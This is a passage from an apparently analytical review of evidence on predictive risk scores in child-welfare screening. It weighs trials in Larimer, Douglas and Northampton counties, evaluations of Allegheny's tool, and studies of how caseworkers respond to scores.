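| High priority | 54.3 | −6.9 | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.59 |

Injury visits fell by 21 percent, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. All six estimates are in the same direction, but they overlap too much to count as separate confirmations.

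Grimon and Mills also put the six categories on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index. Giving teams the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. Children whom courts removed during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children, so the effect is about a ninth of that gap. If the score made no difference when teams didn't look at it, the reduction for children whose scores they did look at was 0.05 divided by 0.73, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

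This is the best evidence so far that a risk score can make children safer, but it is fragile. The researchers had registered the six categories in advance, but not how they would combine them. Other reasonable combinations gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry also lists many other primary outcomes, including the number of characters typed in meeting notes, the time per decision and the rate of investigation. The researchers planned to analyse these overall and by risk score, at the level of the report, the family and the child. With so many possible tests, a few p-values just below 0.05 would not be surprising even if the score had no effect.

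The most striking result was not in the registered plan. About 1.5 percent of the control group fell into the worst 1 percent of the whole sample on the harm index, and access to the score reduced that share by 60 percent, or about 20 children. The paper counts them as 20 children spared maltreatment, at a public saving of at least $62,500 each, and compares the total of $1.25 million with the tool's cost of about $280,000 over two years. The savings estimate depends on the figure of 20 being accurate.

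Errors in the randomisation add to the doubt. The software overwrote some families' assignments in the early months, so the researchers had to drop 238 children. The attempted fix made the software assign each sibling separately when a report listed no mother, and it showed all their scores if any one of them was in the score group. Three siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of being in the control group instead of one in two. The researchers adjust for the number of siblings to correct for this. Another 80 children moved from the control group to the score group partway through. Under a very unfavourable assumption about those children's outcomes, the effect on the index shrinks to 0.041 and the p-value rises to 0.10.

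The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families don't seem to have stopped seeking care. A second check provides only weak evidence that the score itself helped. For 11 percent of the score group, workers tried to see a score but a fault prevented it. Those children did no better than the control group, but the confidence interval for them is wide enough to include the whole benefit that the trial found for everyone else.

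The trial detected no effect on removals or new reports. In the control group, 3.5 percent of children were in foster care at some point during the follow-up. The confidence interval for the score's effect on that share runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a half, so we can learn almost nothing about removals from the trial.

### Why harm fell without more visits to high scorers

The Larimer teams did not respond to the score by investigating more of the children with high scores, which would be an obvious way for it to help. They investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the score, and in both groups they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones.

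An earlier draft reported a slight shift away from high-scoring children when teams could see the score. Grimon and Mills trace this to 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that didn't use the tool, and now exclude those children. The exclusion is sensible, although they made it after seeing the earlier result.

They argue that the teams became better at choosing whom to investigate among children with similar scores. Their main evidence is the later harm to children whom teams screened out. No investigator visited these children, so differences in harm between the groups should mostly reflect which children the teams chose not to investigate. Screened-out children in the score group later had 0.06 standard deviations less harm than those in the control group, although chance could explain the difference. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children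 they visited in the score group, compared with 6 percent in the control group. Both results fit the idea that teams with the score sent investigators to children in more danger.

Suppose two families each have a score of 17 because of many old reports. An investigator visited one family last month, and the new caller is repeating the same complaint. A man with a history of violence has just moved in with the other. The model doesn't use the new call, so it can't tell the families apart. But the score lets a team take in both histories quickly, which leaves more time to ask what has changed. Grimon and Mills think the score helped in this way, by freeing workers to concentrate on facts the model lacked. This would also explain why a high score didn't always lead to a visit. Investigators had already seen 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the year before the report, and another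 visit might have added little.

The teams' notes offer some support. When teams had the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to contain words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". But a worker who writes down three children's scores may mention the "older child" only to keep the numbers straight, and may use "prior" to explain a high score. The researchers also trained a topic model on notes from about 11,000 reports and tested whether the topics could predict which teams had the score. The AUC was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so the notes differed very little overall.

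Almost all the benefit was among difficult cases. When the notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", harm was about 0.10 standard deviations lower in the score group. There was no difference in the other half of cases. The pattern was similar for cases with long discussions and for children with a recent hospital visit. This is consistent with the score saving effort that workers could spend on harder questions, but Grimon and Mills accept that any number on the screen might have had some of the same effect by drawing attention to the family's history.

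The score doesn't seem to have saved much meeting time. Larimer's discussions averaged about 20 minutes and were about a minute, or 5 percent, shorter with the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate from Douglas County was also about 5 percent.

### Estimating what the score would do alone

If the score predicts harm, the county might do even better by investigating the highest-scoring children regardless of the workers' opinions. No trial has tested this, and state law wouldn't have allowed it in Larimer. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the results of a rule of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores.

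Because workers investigated children at about the same rate whatever their score, the rule and the workers would often select different children. Out of 1,000 children, each would select 300 for investigation, but only about 90 would be selected by both. The rule would add about 210 children whom the workers had not investigated and drop about 210 whom they had.

For children on whom the rule and the workers agreed, the control group's hospital records show what happened. The other children need assumptions:

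- For the children whom the rule would drop, the researchers assumed that losing the investigation would have done no harm. This favours the rule.
- For the children whom it would add, they subtracted an assumed benefit, *R*, from each child's harm score, *y*, without letting the result fall below the score of a child who had no relevant hospital visits, *H*.

The estimated harm for an added child is therefore

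$$\max(y_i - R,\ H)$$

The researchers repeated the calculation for many values of *R*. Teams with the score did better than the rule as long as an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation, even though the assumption favoured the rule. A reduction that size would be very large, about twice the difference in harm between removed children and others. But the gap between the teams and the rule was small enough to be due to chance. The paper's abstract says that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation, but this calculation can't establish that for children's health. Still, it gives the county no reason to expect a gain from leaving out the workers.

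A milder policy would keep the workers but require them to investigate the cases with the highest scores, much as Allegheny's high-risk default does. Among screened-out children with a score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average when teams couldn't see the score, and 0.1 above it when they could. The teams with the score were therefore already finding most of the endangered children that a compulsory visit would have caught. The difference has a p-value of 0.07, and it doesn't show how much of the later harm a visit would have prevented.

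The rule would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, without a detectable improvement in those children's health. These estimates all apply to one score, built mainly from past records. A model that also used the new allegation might flag different children.

### Results by race

The Larimer trial included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-average scores, control-group teams investigated about 69 percent of Black children and 27 percent of others, according to the paper's main regression. The paper's text gives this gap as 60 percentage points, but the regression gives 43. When teams could see the score, the rates were about 32 and 30 percent. Workers may have taken a low score to mean that they had no special reason to worry about these children. Among children with high scores, the gap between Black and other children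 was about 11 points in both groups.

This change is large but may not be reliable, because some of the rates are based on as few as 23 children. The researchers' preregistered analysis used the full range of scores instead of dividing them into high and low, and its result was not statistically significant. The overall fall in investigations of Black children was not statistically significant either.

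Larimer's results for health gaps are also uncertain. The estimated differences in harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families all shrank by more than half, but each of these changes could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported that the four changes were highly significant when tested together, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a problem with a software command.

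The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites the earlier Larimer results, along with Rittenhouse and colleagues' before-and-after comparison in Allegheny, to argue that scores narrow racial gaps. Its summary reports that the racial gap in Larimer fell by 50 percent for investigations and 56 percent for injury hospitalisations, but gives no margin of error. In the newest version of the Larimer results, the gap in harm between Black and other children fell by 62 percent, but the p-value is 0.55. The trial gives little reason to think the score widened racial gaps, but it is too small to show that the score narrowed them.

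### Northampton County

The third trial tested a score at a later stage. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors in the score group received a risk score with the usual case records.

Access to the score led to more foster placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for children at lower risk. Access also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

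These supervisors therefore followed the score, unlike Larimer's teams. One likely reason is that they were closer to the placement decision. A screener who sees a high score can only send someone to investigate, but a supervisor with an open case can ask for services or press for removal. Allegheny hides its scores from investigators partly to avoid reinforcing the agency's own behaviour, and the Northampton result suggests this concern is realistic.

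Baron and colleagues conclude that algorithms can improve "targeting". More action for high-scoring children shows that supervisors used the score to direct their attention. Showing that targeting improved also requires evidence that those children were in more danger, or gained more from help, than the children who would otherwise have been helped. In Larimer, hospital records provided some of that evidence.

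### Whether more removals and fewer reports are a benefit

A rise in removals does not show whether children are better off. If the model was trained to predict removal, the rise would also make it look more accurate. Suppose courts remove 35 of every 100 top-scoring children when nobody can see the score, and 45 when supervisors can. The positive predictive value rises from 35 to 45 percent, even though the model uses no new information about these families.

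Fewer later reports sound more clearly like good news, but removal can reduce reports by itself. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom neighbours might report. In this invented example, 40 percent of children at home and 10 percent of children in care are the subject of a new report, whether or not supervisors can see the score:

| Per 100 high-scoring children | Score hidden | Score visible |
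|---|---|---|
| Removed | 20 | 30 |
| Still at home | 80 | 70 |
| At home, with a new report | 32 | 28 |
| In care, with a new report | 2 | 3 |
| All with a new report | 34 | 31 |

New reports fall by 9 percent, although no child who stays at home is any safer. Some of the fall may reflect real protection, because children can't be hurt at home while they are living elsewhere. But the count doesn't include the distress of separation, and it would fall even if the ten extra children removed had been safe with their parents.

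Leaving out the removed children wouldn't solve the problem. If supervisors with the score remove the ten children whom people were most likely to report again, the 70 who remain will have fewer reports on average, even if nothing has changed for them. A fair comparison includes every high-scoring child in both groups, wherever they live. It also needs outcomes that mean the same thing at home and in care, such as serious injuries, school attendance or children's own accounts of how they are doing.

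Services, by contrast, can raise the number of reports, because a family that receives more help also meets more professionals, who may notice and report new problems. A fall in reports despite that extra attention would be encouraging, especially among children who had stayed at home.

Larimer's data show that reports can be an unreliable measure of harm. New reports fell by about 5 percent overall, with a confidence interval from a fall of 17 percent to a rise of 8 percent. Reports from the police, which investigators often substantiate, fell by 12.5 percent, while reports from school staff rose by 7.6 percent. Each of these changes could be due to chance. But if reports had been the only data available, the trial would have looked like a failure, and no one would have noticed the fall in injury visits.

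### Comparing the trials

| | Douglas | Larimer | Northampton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Screening teams | Screening teams | Supervisors |
| Effect on decisions | Slightly shorter discussions, some change in investigation rates | No change in the number of investigations | More placements and services at highest risk |
| Evidence about later harm | Too little power | Fewer hospital visits for injury | Fewer new reports |
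| Who records that evidence | Not applicable | Hospitals | The child-protection agency |

The trials tested different decisions and none could detect every effect that matters, so their results don't contradict each other. Effects on rare outcomes are the hardest to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent fall in removals from Larimer's rate of 3.5 percent, a trial would need about 36,000 children, even if siblings counted as independent cases. Larimer's agency received reports about only 7,723 different children in 17 months. A trial measuring deaths would have to be far larger. Several counties would need to run the same trial and pool their results.

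Low power also makes significant findings likely to overstate the effect, because a trial that is barely large enough is more likely to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the effect. The true reduction in injuries in a county like Larimer is therefore probably smaller than 21 percent.

Other counties may also use a score differently. Larimer's workers discussed each report in a group, knew which facts the model used and had information of their own. A screener who works alone, has already taken many calls and sees a score that includes the allegation might defer to the score.

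### Deciding about one child

These trials don't show that a screener who sees a score of 20 should send an investigator. In Larimer, harm fell even though teams didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. In Northampton, supervisors acted more often on the highest scores and placements rose, but that doesn't show that removal was right for any of those children.

The averages also hide any children the score made worse off. Larimer's result amounts to 34 fewer injury visits for every 1,000 children whose scores were available. The score might have prevented 34 visits and caused none, or prevented 60 and caused 26. The trial can't distinguish these cases because each child's outcome was observed either with the score available or without it, never both. Some harm is plausible because the number of investigations stayed the same, so if a team uses the score to choose one more child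 to investigate, another child goes without an investigation.

A screener can still use the score as a short summary of the past to weigh against the new call, as the Larimer teams seem to have done. According to the notes from one of their meetings, three children had scores of 8, 2 and 1. The team decided that the allegation didn't meet the criteria for an investigation and suggested voluntary services. If the caller had clearly alleged sexual abuse, state law would have required an investigation despite the low scores. Even if all three children had scored 20, the team couldn't have sent an investigator unless the new allegation met the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

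## Comparisons before and after real tools were introduced

Allegheny County gave its score to all its screeners at once in August 2016, so there was no group of families whose scores stayed hidden. To see what the score changed, researchers have to compare reports from before and after the launch. Such a study can use every report a county receives, and about half of Allegheny's involve a Black child, so it covers far more Black families than Larimer's trial did. But anything else that changed around the same time can look like an effect of the score.

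### Separating a tool from everything else that changed

Suppose a county investigates 48 percent of reports in the year before it introduces a tool and 46 percent in the year after. The tool lowered the investigation rate by two percentage points only if the rate would have stayed at 48 percent without it.

In an interrupted time series, the researcher uses the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened. She fits a straight line to the monthly rates before the launch, extends it past the launch date, and measures how far the later rates depart from it:

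$$\text{rate}_t = a + b\,t + c\,D_t + d\,(t-t_0)\,D_t$$

Here *t* counts months, *t*₀ is the launch, and *D* is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. The slope before the launch is *b*, the jump at the launch is *c*, and the change in slope afterwards is *d*. If the rate had been falling by half a point a month, a rate that holds steady after the launch counts as an effect. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the tool and that nothing else changed abruptly at the launch.

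Difference-in-differences relies on a comparison group instead of a trend. The researcher takes the change in the group that the tool affects, *A*, and subtracts the change in a group that it doesn't affect, *B*:

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, though they can start at different levels. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can check whether the groups' trends matched before the tool was launched, but not whether they would have kept matching without it.

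### The Stanford evaluation of Allegheny's first version

Allegheny County hired two Stanford researchers, who are not among the tool's developers, to evaluate it. The county human services department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the evaluation as independent and the contract as competitive. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the four months in between, when the software scored a report only if it recognised one of the children, which left many newborns without scores.

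They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again within two months. A decision to screen out counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. The estimates below adjust for differences between the children and households in the two periods.

| | Before | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
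|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate decisions to investigate | 43.7% | 46.6% | +2.9 (+1.0 to +4.8) |
| The same, White children | 43.0% | 49.5% | +6.5 (+3.6 to +9.3) |
| The same, Black children | 45.5% | 45.4% | −0.1 (−2.7 to +2.6) |
| Accurate decisions to screen out | 84.7% | 83.5% | −1.2 (−2.5 to +0.1) |
| Children investigated | 48.8% | 45.7% | −3.1 (−6.5 to +0.4) |

The overall gain of 2.9 points is an average over an initial jump and a later decline. In the time series, the accuracy of decisions to investigate rose by 10.2 points at the launch and then fell by almost half a point a month. By early 2018 it was back to roughly 43 percent, its average before the tool. Accuracy had also been slowly falling before the launch, so it was still about five points above where that trend would have put it. Whether any benefit remained by then depends on whether the earlier fall would have continued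 without the tool.

The choice of method could also lead a county to opposite conclusions about its investigators' caseloads. The share of children investigated had been falling by 0.45 points a month before the launch, then levelled off. The evaluators conclude that the tool and the policies that came with it halted a decline. Comparing only the shares before and after the launch would suggest that the tool cut investigations, because the share was lower afterward.

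The accuracy measure depends on what the agency itself later did. Investigators couldn't see the score, but they could see the family's history, and a long history raises both the score and, presumably, the chance that an investigator opens a case. A rise in accuracy therefore shows that screeners and investigators agreed more often, which is weaker evidence than a fall in injuries would be.

The county also changed several other rules when it completed the launch. Staff had previously been required to visit the home before screening out a report that included a child under seven. The county lowered that age to four and added compulsory visits for home-schooled children and for families with four or more uninvestigated reports in two years. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, also began to make recommendations. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that accuracy in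 screening out reports fell most clearly for children aged four to six, whose age no longer required a visit. They suspect that this rule change caused the loss, but the method cannot separate its effect from that of the score.

The evaluators also checked 11 screeners who had handled many reports in both periods. The differences between these screeners didn't shrink significantly, although 11 people are too few to rule out an improvement.

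*Allegheny Family Screening Tool evaluation* (2019), an announcement from the developers' research centre, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, lists improved accuracy and smaller racial disparities in case openings as key findings. In the unadjusted figures, further action or a new report followed for 39 percent of investigated White children and 47 percent of investigated Black children before the launch, and for 46 and 47 percent after it. The gap almost closed because the figure rose for White children and stayed the same for Black children. This can be read as fairer decisions if the measure is treated as an outcome, or as better decisions only for White children if it is treated as a test of accuracy. Almost all of the roughly 24 additional children a month whom screeners correctly sent to investigation were White.

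### The second Stanford evaluation

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared the same early period with reports from October 2019 to October 2020, when screeners were using a later version of the score. Because more than three years separate the two periods, they dropped the time series and relied on statistical adjustment. The pandemic also began partway through the later period. To see what had changed for reasons other than the tool, they also looked at reports of abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate whatever the score.

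Staff investigated about 2 percentage points more of the neglect-type reports, almost entirely because they investigated many more of those with the high-risk flag. This increase is the intended effect of the flag's default, and it is good evidence that screeners' decisions moved towards the model's ranking.

The later outcomes are harder to interpret. Among investigated neglect-type reports, the chance that the county accepted the family for services fell by 8 points, or 20 percent. Allegheny County DHS's own summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, gives a fall of 18.4 percent for abuse reports, so most of the change was probably unrelated to the score. Removals within 180 days of an investigated report fell by 2.7 points for neglect-type reports and by 1.5 for abuse reports. The tool might explain the 1.2-point difference. New reports within 180 days fell by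 1.2 points after a neglect-type investigation but did not fall significantly after an abuse investigation.

The 2019 evaluation counted more action after an investigation as greater accuracy. By that standard, accuracy fell in the later period, since staff opened fewer cases. The evaluation also suggests that fewer removals and repeat reports may mean that investigations and services were reaching families they could help. That is possible, but if screeners were sending higher-risk families to investigators, removals among those families should have risen, unless the help worked or the county and courts had become more reluctant to remove children. Because either a rise or a fall in removals could count as success, the result only weakly supports either interpretation.

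The evaluators warn that they can't fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes, or say what would have happened without the pandemic. Allegheny County DHS more confidently attributes lower removal rates to "improvements in screening decisions". It also reports that the entire racial gap in removals disappeared, but does not mark that result as statistically significant. The evaluators write that some racial gaps in later outcomes narrowed while others widened.

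### The gap between Black and White families

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied race in more detail in their sample of neglect-type reports from 2010 to 2019. They counted a report as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as White if it named a White child and no Black child. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and disclose interests in a data-analytics consultancy, while Rittenhouse has no such tie to the consultancy.

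The researchers subtracted the change for reports about White children from the change for reports about Black children. Screeners saw scores for both groups, so neither group shows what would have happened without the tool. The result therefore measures the tool's effect on the gap between the groups rather than on either group, and it assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool.

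Before the tool launched, staff investigated reports about Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than reports about White children. After the launch, the gap fell by 3.3 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.9 to 4.8. Part of the original gap came from differences in the allegations, the people reporting, the children's ages and the scores. Among reports similar in these ways, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and fell by 3.1 points afterward.

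The largest change was among reports scoring 18 or more, where the gap fell from about 9 points to about 3. The overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then widened again, but the drop among high-scoring reports lasted. Screeners can get used to a score and stop looking at it, while a default that requires a supervisor to override it keeps applying to every flagged report. The lasting part of the effect may therefore come from the default rather than the information in the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues also warn that tools without such a default may have different effects.

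There are two reasons for caution about the 3.3 points. First, the gap was unusually small in the quarter just before the launch, and compared with that quarter the later ones show no clear fall. Second, the timing of the launch seems to have been related to other changes in screening, although the researchers write that, as far as they know, it was not. The Stanford evaluators list new rules on home visits and screeners' duties. One of these, a compulsory visit for families with many uninvestigated reports, could easily affect Black and White families differently.

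### Removals and the comparison with abuse reports

For removals, the researchers could use a better comparison group. If the county had started a general effort to remove fewer Black children, the racial gap should have narrowed even for abuse reports, where the score plays no part. They therefore measured how much the gap narrowed for neglect-type reports, then subtracted the narrowing for abuse reports. These are the gaps in removals within three months, in percentage points, before the researchers adjusted for differences between reports:

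| | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect-type reports | 3.90 | 2.04 | −1.86 |
| Abuse reports | 2.94 | 2.72 | −0.22 |
| Difference | | | −1.64 |

With adjustment, the gap fell by an estimated 1.7 points, or about 48 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to almost no change. The estimate is less precise partly because the county had deleted older abuse reports, so the comparison could only begin in 2015. Investigators didn't see the score, so any real effect must have come from changes in which families they visited.

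The comparison depends on the assumption that, without the tool, the racial gap would have changed in the same way for abuse reports and neglect-type reports. After the launch, the share of abuse reports that investigators substantiated fell from 21 to 12 percent for White children and from 24 to 13 percent for Black children. The decline was similar for both races, so it doesn't necessarily bias the estimate, but it makes abuse reports a less convincing guide to what would have happened to neglect-type reports.

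The county has publicised larger effects. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* says the investigation gap for the highest-risk reports fell by 83 percent and the removal gap fell by 73 percent. These figures come from an earlier version of the same research, and the 2026 figures are 65 and 48 percent.

### Counting errors by later removals

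A smaller gap could result from worse decisions, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted two kinds of error, missed cases and needless investigations. They counted a case as missed if a removal followed within six months of a screen-out. They defined needless investigations in two ways, as those with no removal within six months and as those with no substantiated allegation.

| Per 1,000 reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
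|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a removal | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Investigated, no removal | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Missed cases and investigations without a removal both fell, which suggests that staff became better at choosing families whom courts would later separate. Investigating more families would have reduced missed cases but increased investigations without a removal. The improvement was consistent with the tool's design. Missed cases fell among high-scoring reports, and investigations without a removal fell among lower-scoring reports, though they rose among high-scoring ones.

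The researchers note that missed cases fell by 22 percent for White reports and 11 percent for Black reports, and infer that the tool mainly added high-risk White families to the investigation list. But the absolute falls were almost identical, at 3.3 and 3.2 per 1,000. The percentages differ because the Black rate started twice as high. The fall for Black reports is also less certain than its p-value of 0.047 suggests, because that value comes from a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility of improvement. A standard two-sided test would give about 0.09.

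Using removals to count errors is flawed because removal is an imperfect proxy for harm. For example, a visit counts as needless even if it gets the family help and keeps the child at home. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that removal decisions contain errors and biases, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed those errors and biases. If so, a fall in the error rate can still be informative, but it doesn't show that any particular decision was right.

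### A county that had scores only in the morning

In a large county in the western United States, a fault in the case-management system let teams see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which created something closer to an experiment. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines reports from October 2020 to September 2023, before and after the tool's launch in December 2021. Vaithianathan's research centre builds tools of this kind.

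The researchers found no reliable overall effect on how often teams investigated. Teams with the score were less likely to screen in lower-risk reports. When they did screen one in, they were more likely to choose an informal family assessment over a formal investigation. In the fullest model, the screen-in rate for reports labelled "low" fell by about 9 points. There was no clear change for higher-risk reports. The effects were strongest in the first months and then weakened, although teams consulted the score more often over time. The researchers suggest that workers had either learned what they could from the score or come to disregard it.

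A difference-in-differences comparison requires the morning and afternoon teams' screen-in rates from both before and after the launch. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent. The earlier rates are missing because the timestamps were too unreliable for the researchers to identify which meetings were in the morning and which were in the afternoon. If morning teams had always screened in 11 percentage points more, the score made no difference. If the earlier gap was 20 points, the score reduced the screen-in rate by nine points, and if the gap was five, the score increased the rate by six. The paper's abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, but according to its discussion of limitations, such a design was impossible.

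The reported sample of about 130,000 observations is also misleading, because the main regressions use only 6,845. To make up for the missing labels, the researchers adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the type of report. These adjustments can't remove every difference between mornings and afternoons, because the mix of callers varied over the day and the hotline supervisor could hold some reports for a later meeting.

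A comparison of cases in which teams did and didn't consult the score is weaker still, because teams may have looked it up when a case worried them. Courts removed 0.36 percent of children within 75 days when teams had used the score and 0.13 percent when they hadn't. The first rate is nearly three times the second, but the two rates represent only about 16 and 10 children. One table in the paper shows fewer repeat reports within two years when teams used the score, and another shows more.

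A better test in the same paper compares reports just above and just below the boundaries between the tool's coloured bands. Two children with nearly the same predicted risk can appear in orange and red, so a sudden difference in how teams treat them probably comes from the colour. At most boundaries, teams' decisions did not change. From orange ("high") to red ("very high"), teams screened in more reports and ordered more formal investigations. From "very low" to "low", they screened in fewer reports. A higher risk label should not have that effect, which suggests that some of these results are due to chance. If the effect at the red boundary is real, a trivial difference in a child's record can change whether an investigator visits.

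### Evidence from more counties

An evaluation of one county can't show whether its results depend on local rules. Parker and colleagues (2022) evaluated Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, a commercial tool that Illinois has withdrawn, and found that its effects varied between counties in the same state. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, investigations of poorer families increased in some counties, while disparities shrank in others.

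Eiermann (2024) used aggregate data from 121 counties across the country and found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Gaps between racial groups narrowed, but interventions in poor families may have increased. Comparing racial groups is therefore not enough to judge fairness, because a county could treat Black and White families more alike by intervening more in the lives of poor families of both races.

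Both studies concern tools that staff use after a report has been screened in, so they don't contradict the results from Allegheny's hotline. Aggregate data are also hard to interpret, because a county that buys a predictive tool may be making other reforms at the same time, and a change in its average rate doesn't show which children were treated differently.

### Fairer rates and better decisions

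Suppose a county receives reports about 100 Black and 100 White children, and 20 children in each group are in danger. After it introduces a score, its staff investigate five fewer Black children:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Endangered Black children visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 40 | 12 |
| After, if the five were safe | 45 | 40 | 12 |
| After, if the five were in danger | 45 | 40 | 7 |

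The racial gap halves in both versions. In one, five families avoid a needless investigation, and in the other, five children lose a visit they needed. Screening rates can't distinguish the two. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince likewise say of their own results that a change in a measured gap could mean the real disparity grew or shrank, because nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in each group.

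Rittenhouse and colleagues compare Black and White families with the same "potential for future maltreatment", meaning the same chance that a child would be removed within six months if staff screened out the report. Among these families, the investigation rate was about 9 to 10 percentage points higher for Black families before the launch and about 6 to 7 points higher after it. This comparison is more informative than the raw gap. But if agencies and courts remove Black children more readily than White children in equal danger, removal rates will overstate the danger in Black families and make some of the unfair gap look justified.

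There is reasonable evidence for a more modest benefit, consistency. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that among 29 screeners who worked both before and after the launch, racial gaps varied much less from one screener to another afterward, so it mattered less to a family which screener answered the phone. But screeners who agree with each other can still be wrong about a child.

### What a trial could add in Allegheny

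These studies measured what happened after a county adopted a score, a default, new visiting rules and new duties for screeners, all at about the same time. A randomized trial could separate their effects. For instance, the county could show the high-risk flag and its default for a random half of households with scores of 18 or more, and only the number for the rest. Both groups would be subject to the same rules, screeners and pandemic conditions. The result would show whether the default causes the changes, which matters to counties that plan to display a score without one.

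A trial could also measure harm with hospital records, as Larimer's did. The Allegheny before-and-after studies used only new reports, case openings, substantiation and removals, so they don't show whether children were hurt less often.

A cheaper approach would be to compare families just below the high-risk threshold with those just above it, whose predicted risk is almost the same. Rittenhouse and colleagues mention ongoing research at this threshold. If children just above it later have fewer injuries than those just below, that would be evidence that the extra investigations help families near the threshold. The county would need other evidence for a child with a score of 20, or for one with a score of 5 and an alarming new allegation.

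## Observation of caseworkers using scores

Agencies that use risk scores leave the screening decision to their staff and rely on them to notice when a score is wrong about a child. This works only if workers have relevant information that the model doesn't use, and act on it when they disagree with the score. To find out whether they do, researchers have read transcripts of meetings, sat beside screeners as they took calls, and studied what staff did while a software fault was showing them wrong scores.

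### Team meetings in Douglas County

During its randomised trial, Douglas County filmed some of its screening meetings for researchers. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues analysed the transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 reports. Only some of the teams could see scores.

Teams spent about 12 minutes on the average report, although some reports took one minute and others 40. They went through the family's history with the agency and the courts, read the new report and discussed it. The county told them to open the score only after that discussion and then take it into account. By then they had usually reached a view, which the score either matched or conflicted with.

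When a score matched the team's judgement, the team moved on, and the researchers found no case in which a worker criticised such a score. When a score conflicted with their judgement, workers looked for faults in the tool. In one meeting, a worker guessed that a score would be 8 and learned that it was 15. The worker asked whether the family had much history, heard that it did not, and decided to stick with 8. A team that questions only the scores it disagrees with may catch some false alarms, but it will miss a score that is wrong in the same direction as its own judgement.

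Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". A third team gave little weight to an 8, although it meant a predicted chance of removal below 5 percent, a fairly clear sign of low risk. The chart beside the score showed the percentage, but workers discussed only the number from 1 to 20. Many people would take 8 out of 20 to mean a 40 percent risk, or at least a moderate one. Displaying the percentage more prominently than the rank might prevent this misreading, but nobody seems to have tested that in Douglas County.

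A high score changed a decision in only two cases. In the first, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. The child had cuts that might have come from scratching, but nobody could rule out abuse. After seeing a score of 16, one worker urged the others to take that doubt seriously, and the team reversed its decision. In the second, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with this. The team then alerted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a joint investigation. The scores gave the teams no new facts about the alleged abuse, but made them less willing to leave doubts unresolved.

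Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with higher scores, and found no association. They take this as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions. But the sample was small, and by the published margin of error, the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 3 times the odds at a score of 1. Even an association wouldn't have shown that the score influenced anyone, because workers who know a family's history can reach the same conclusion as the model without seeing its output.

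The recordings also come from the tool's first months in one county, and the workers knew researchers would watch the recordings. The county has since updated the tool.

### Facts the model lacked

The workers' objections were not just excuses. The Douglas County model used nothing from the new report, and teams often knew things that could change a sensible estimate:

- **Custody.** Workers knew which parent a child stayed with and whether a new partner or a grandparent lived there.
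- **The reporter's credibility.** They trusted doctors and police officers, and were wary of adults in the middle of a divorce.
- **Recent events.** A parent might have just separated, stopped taking medication or been sober for two weeks.
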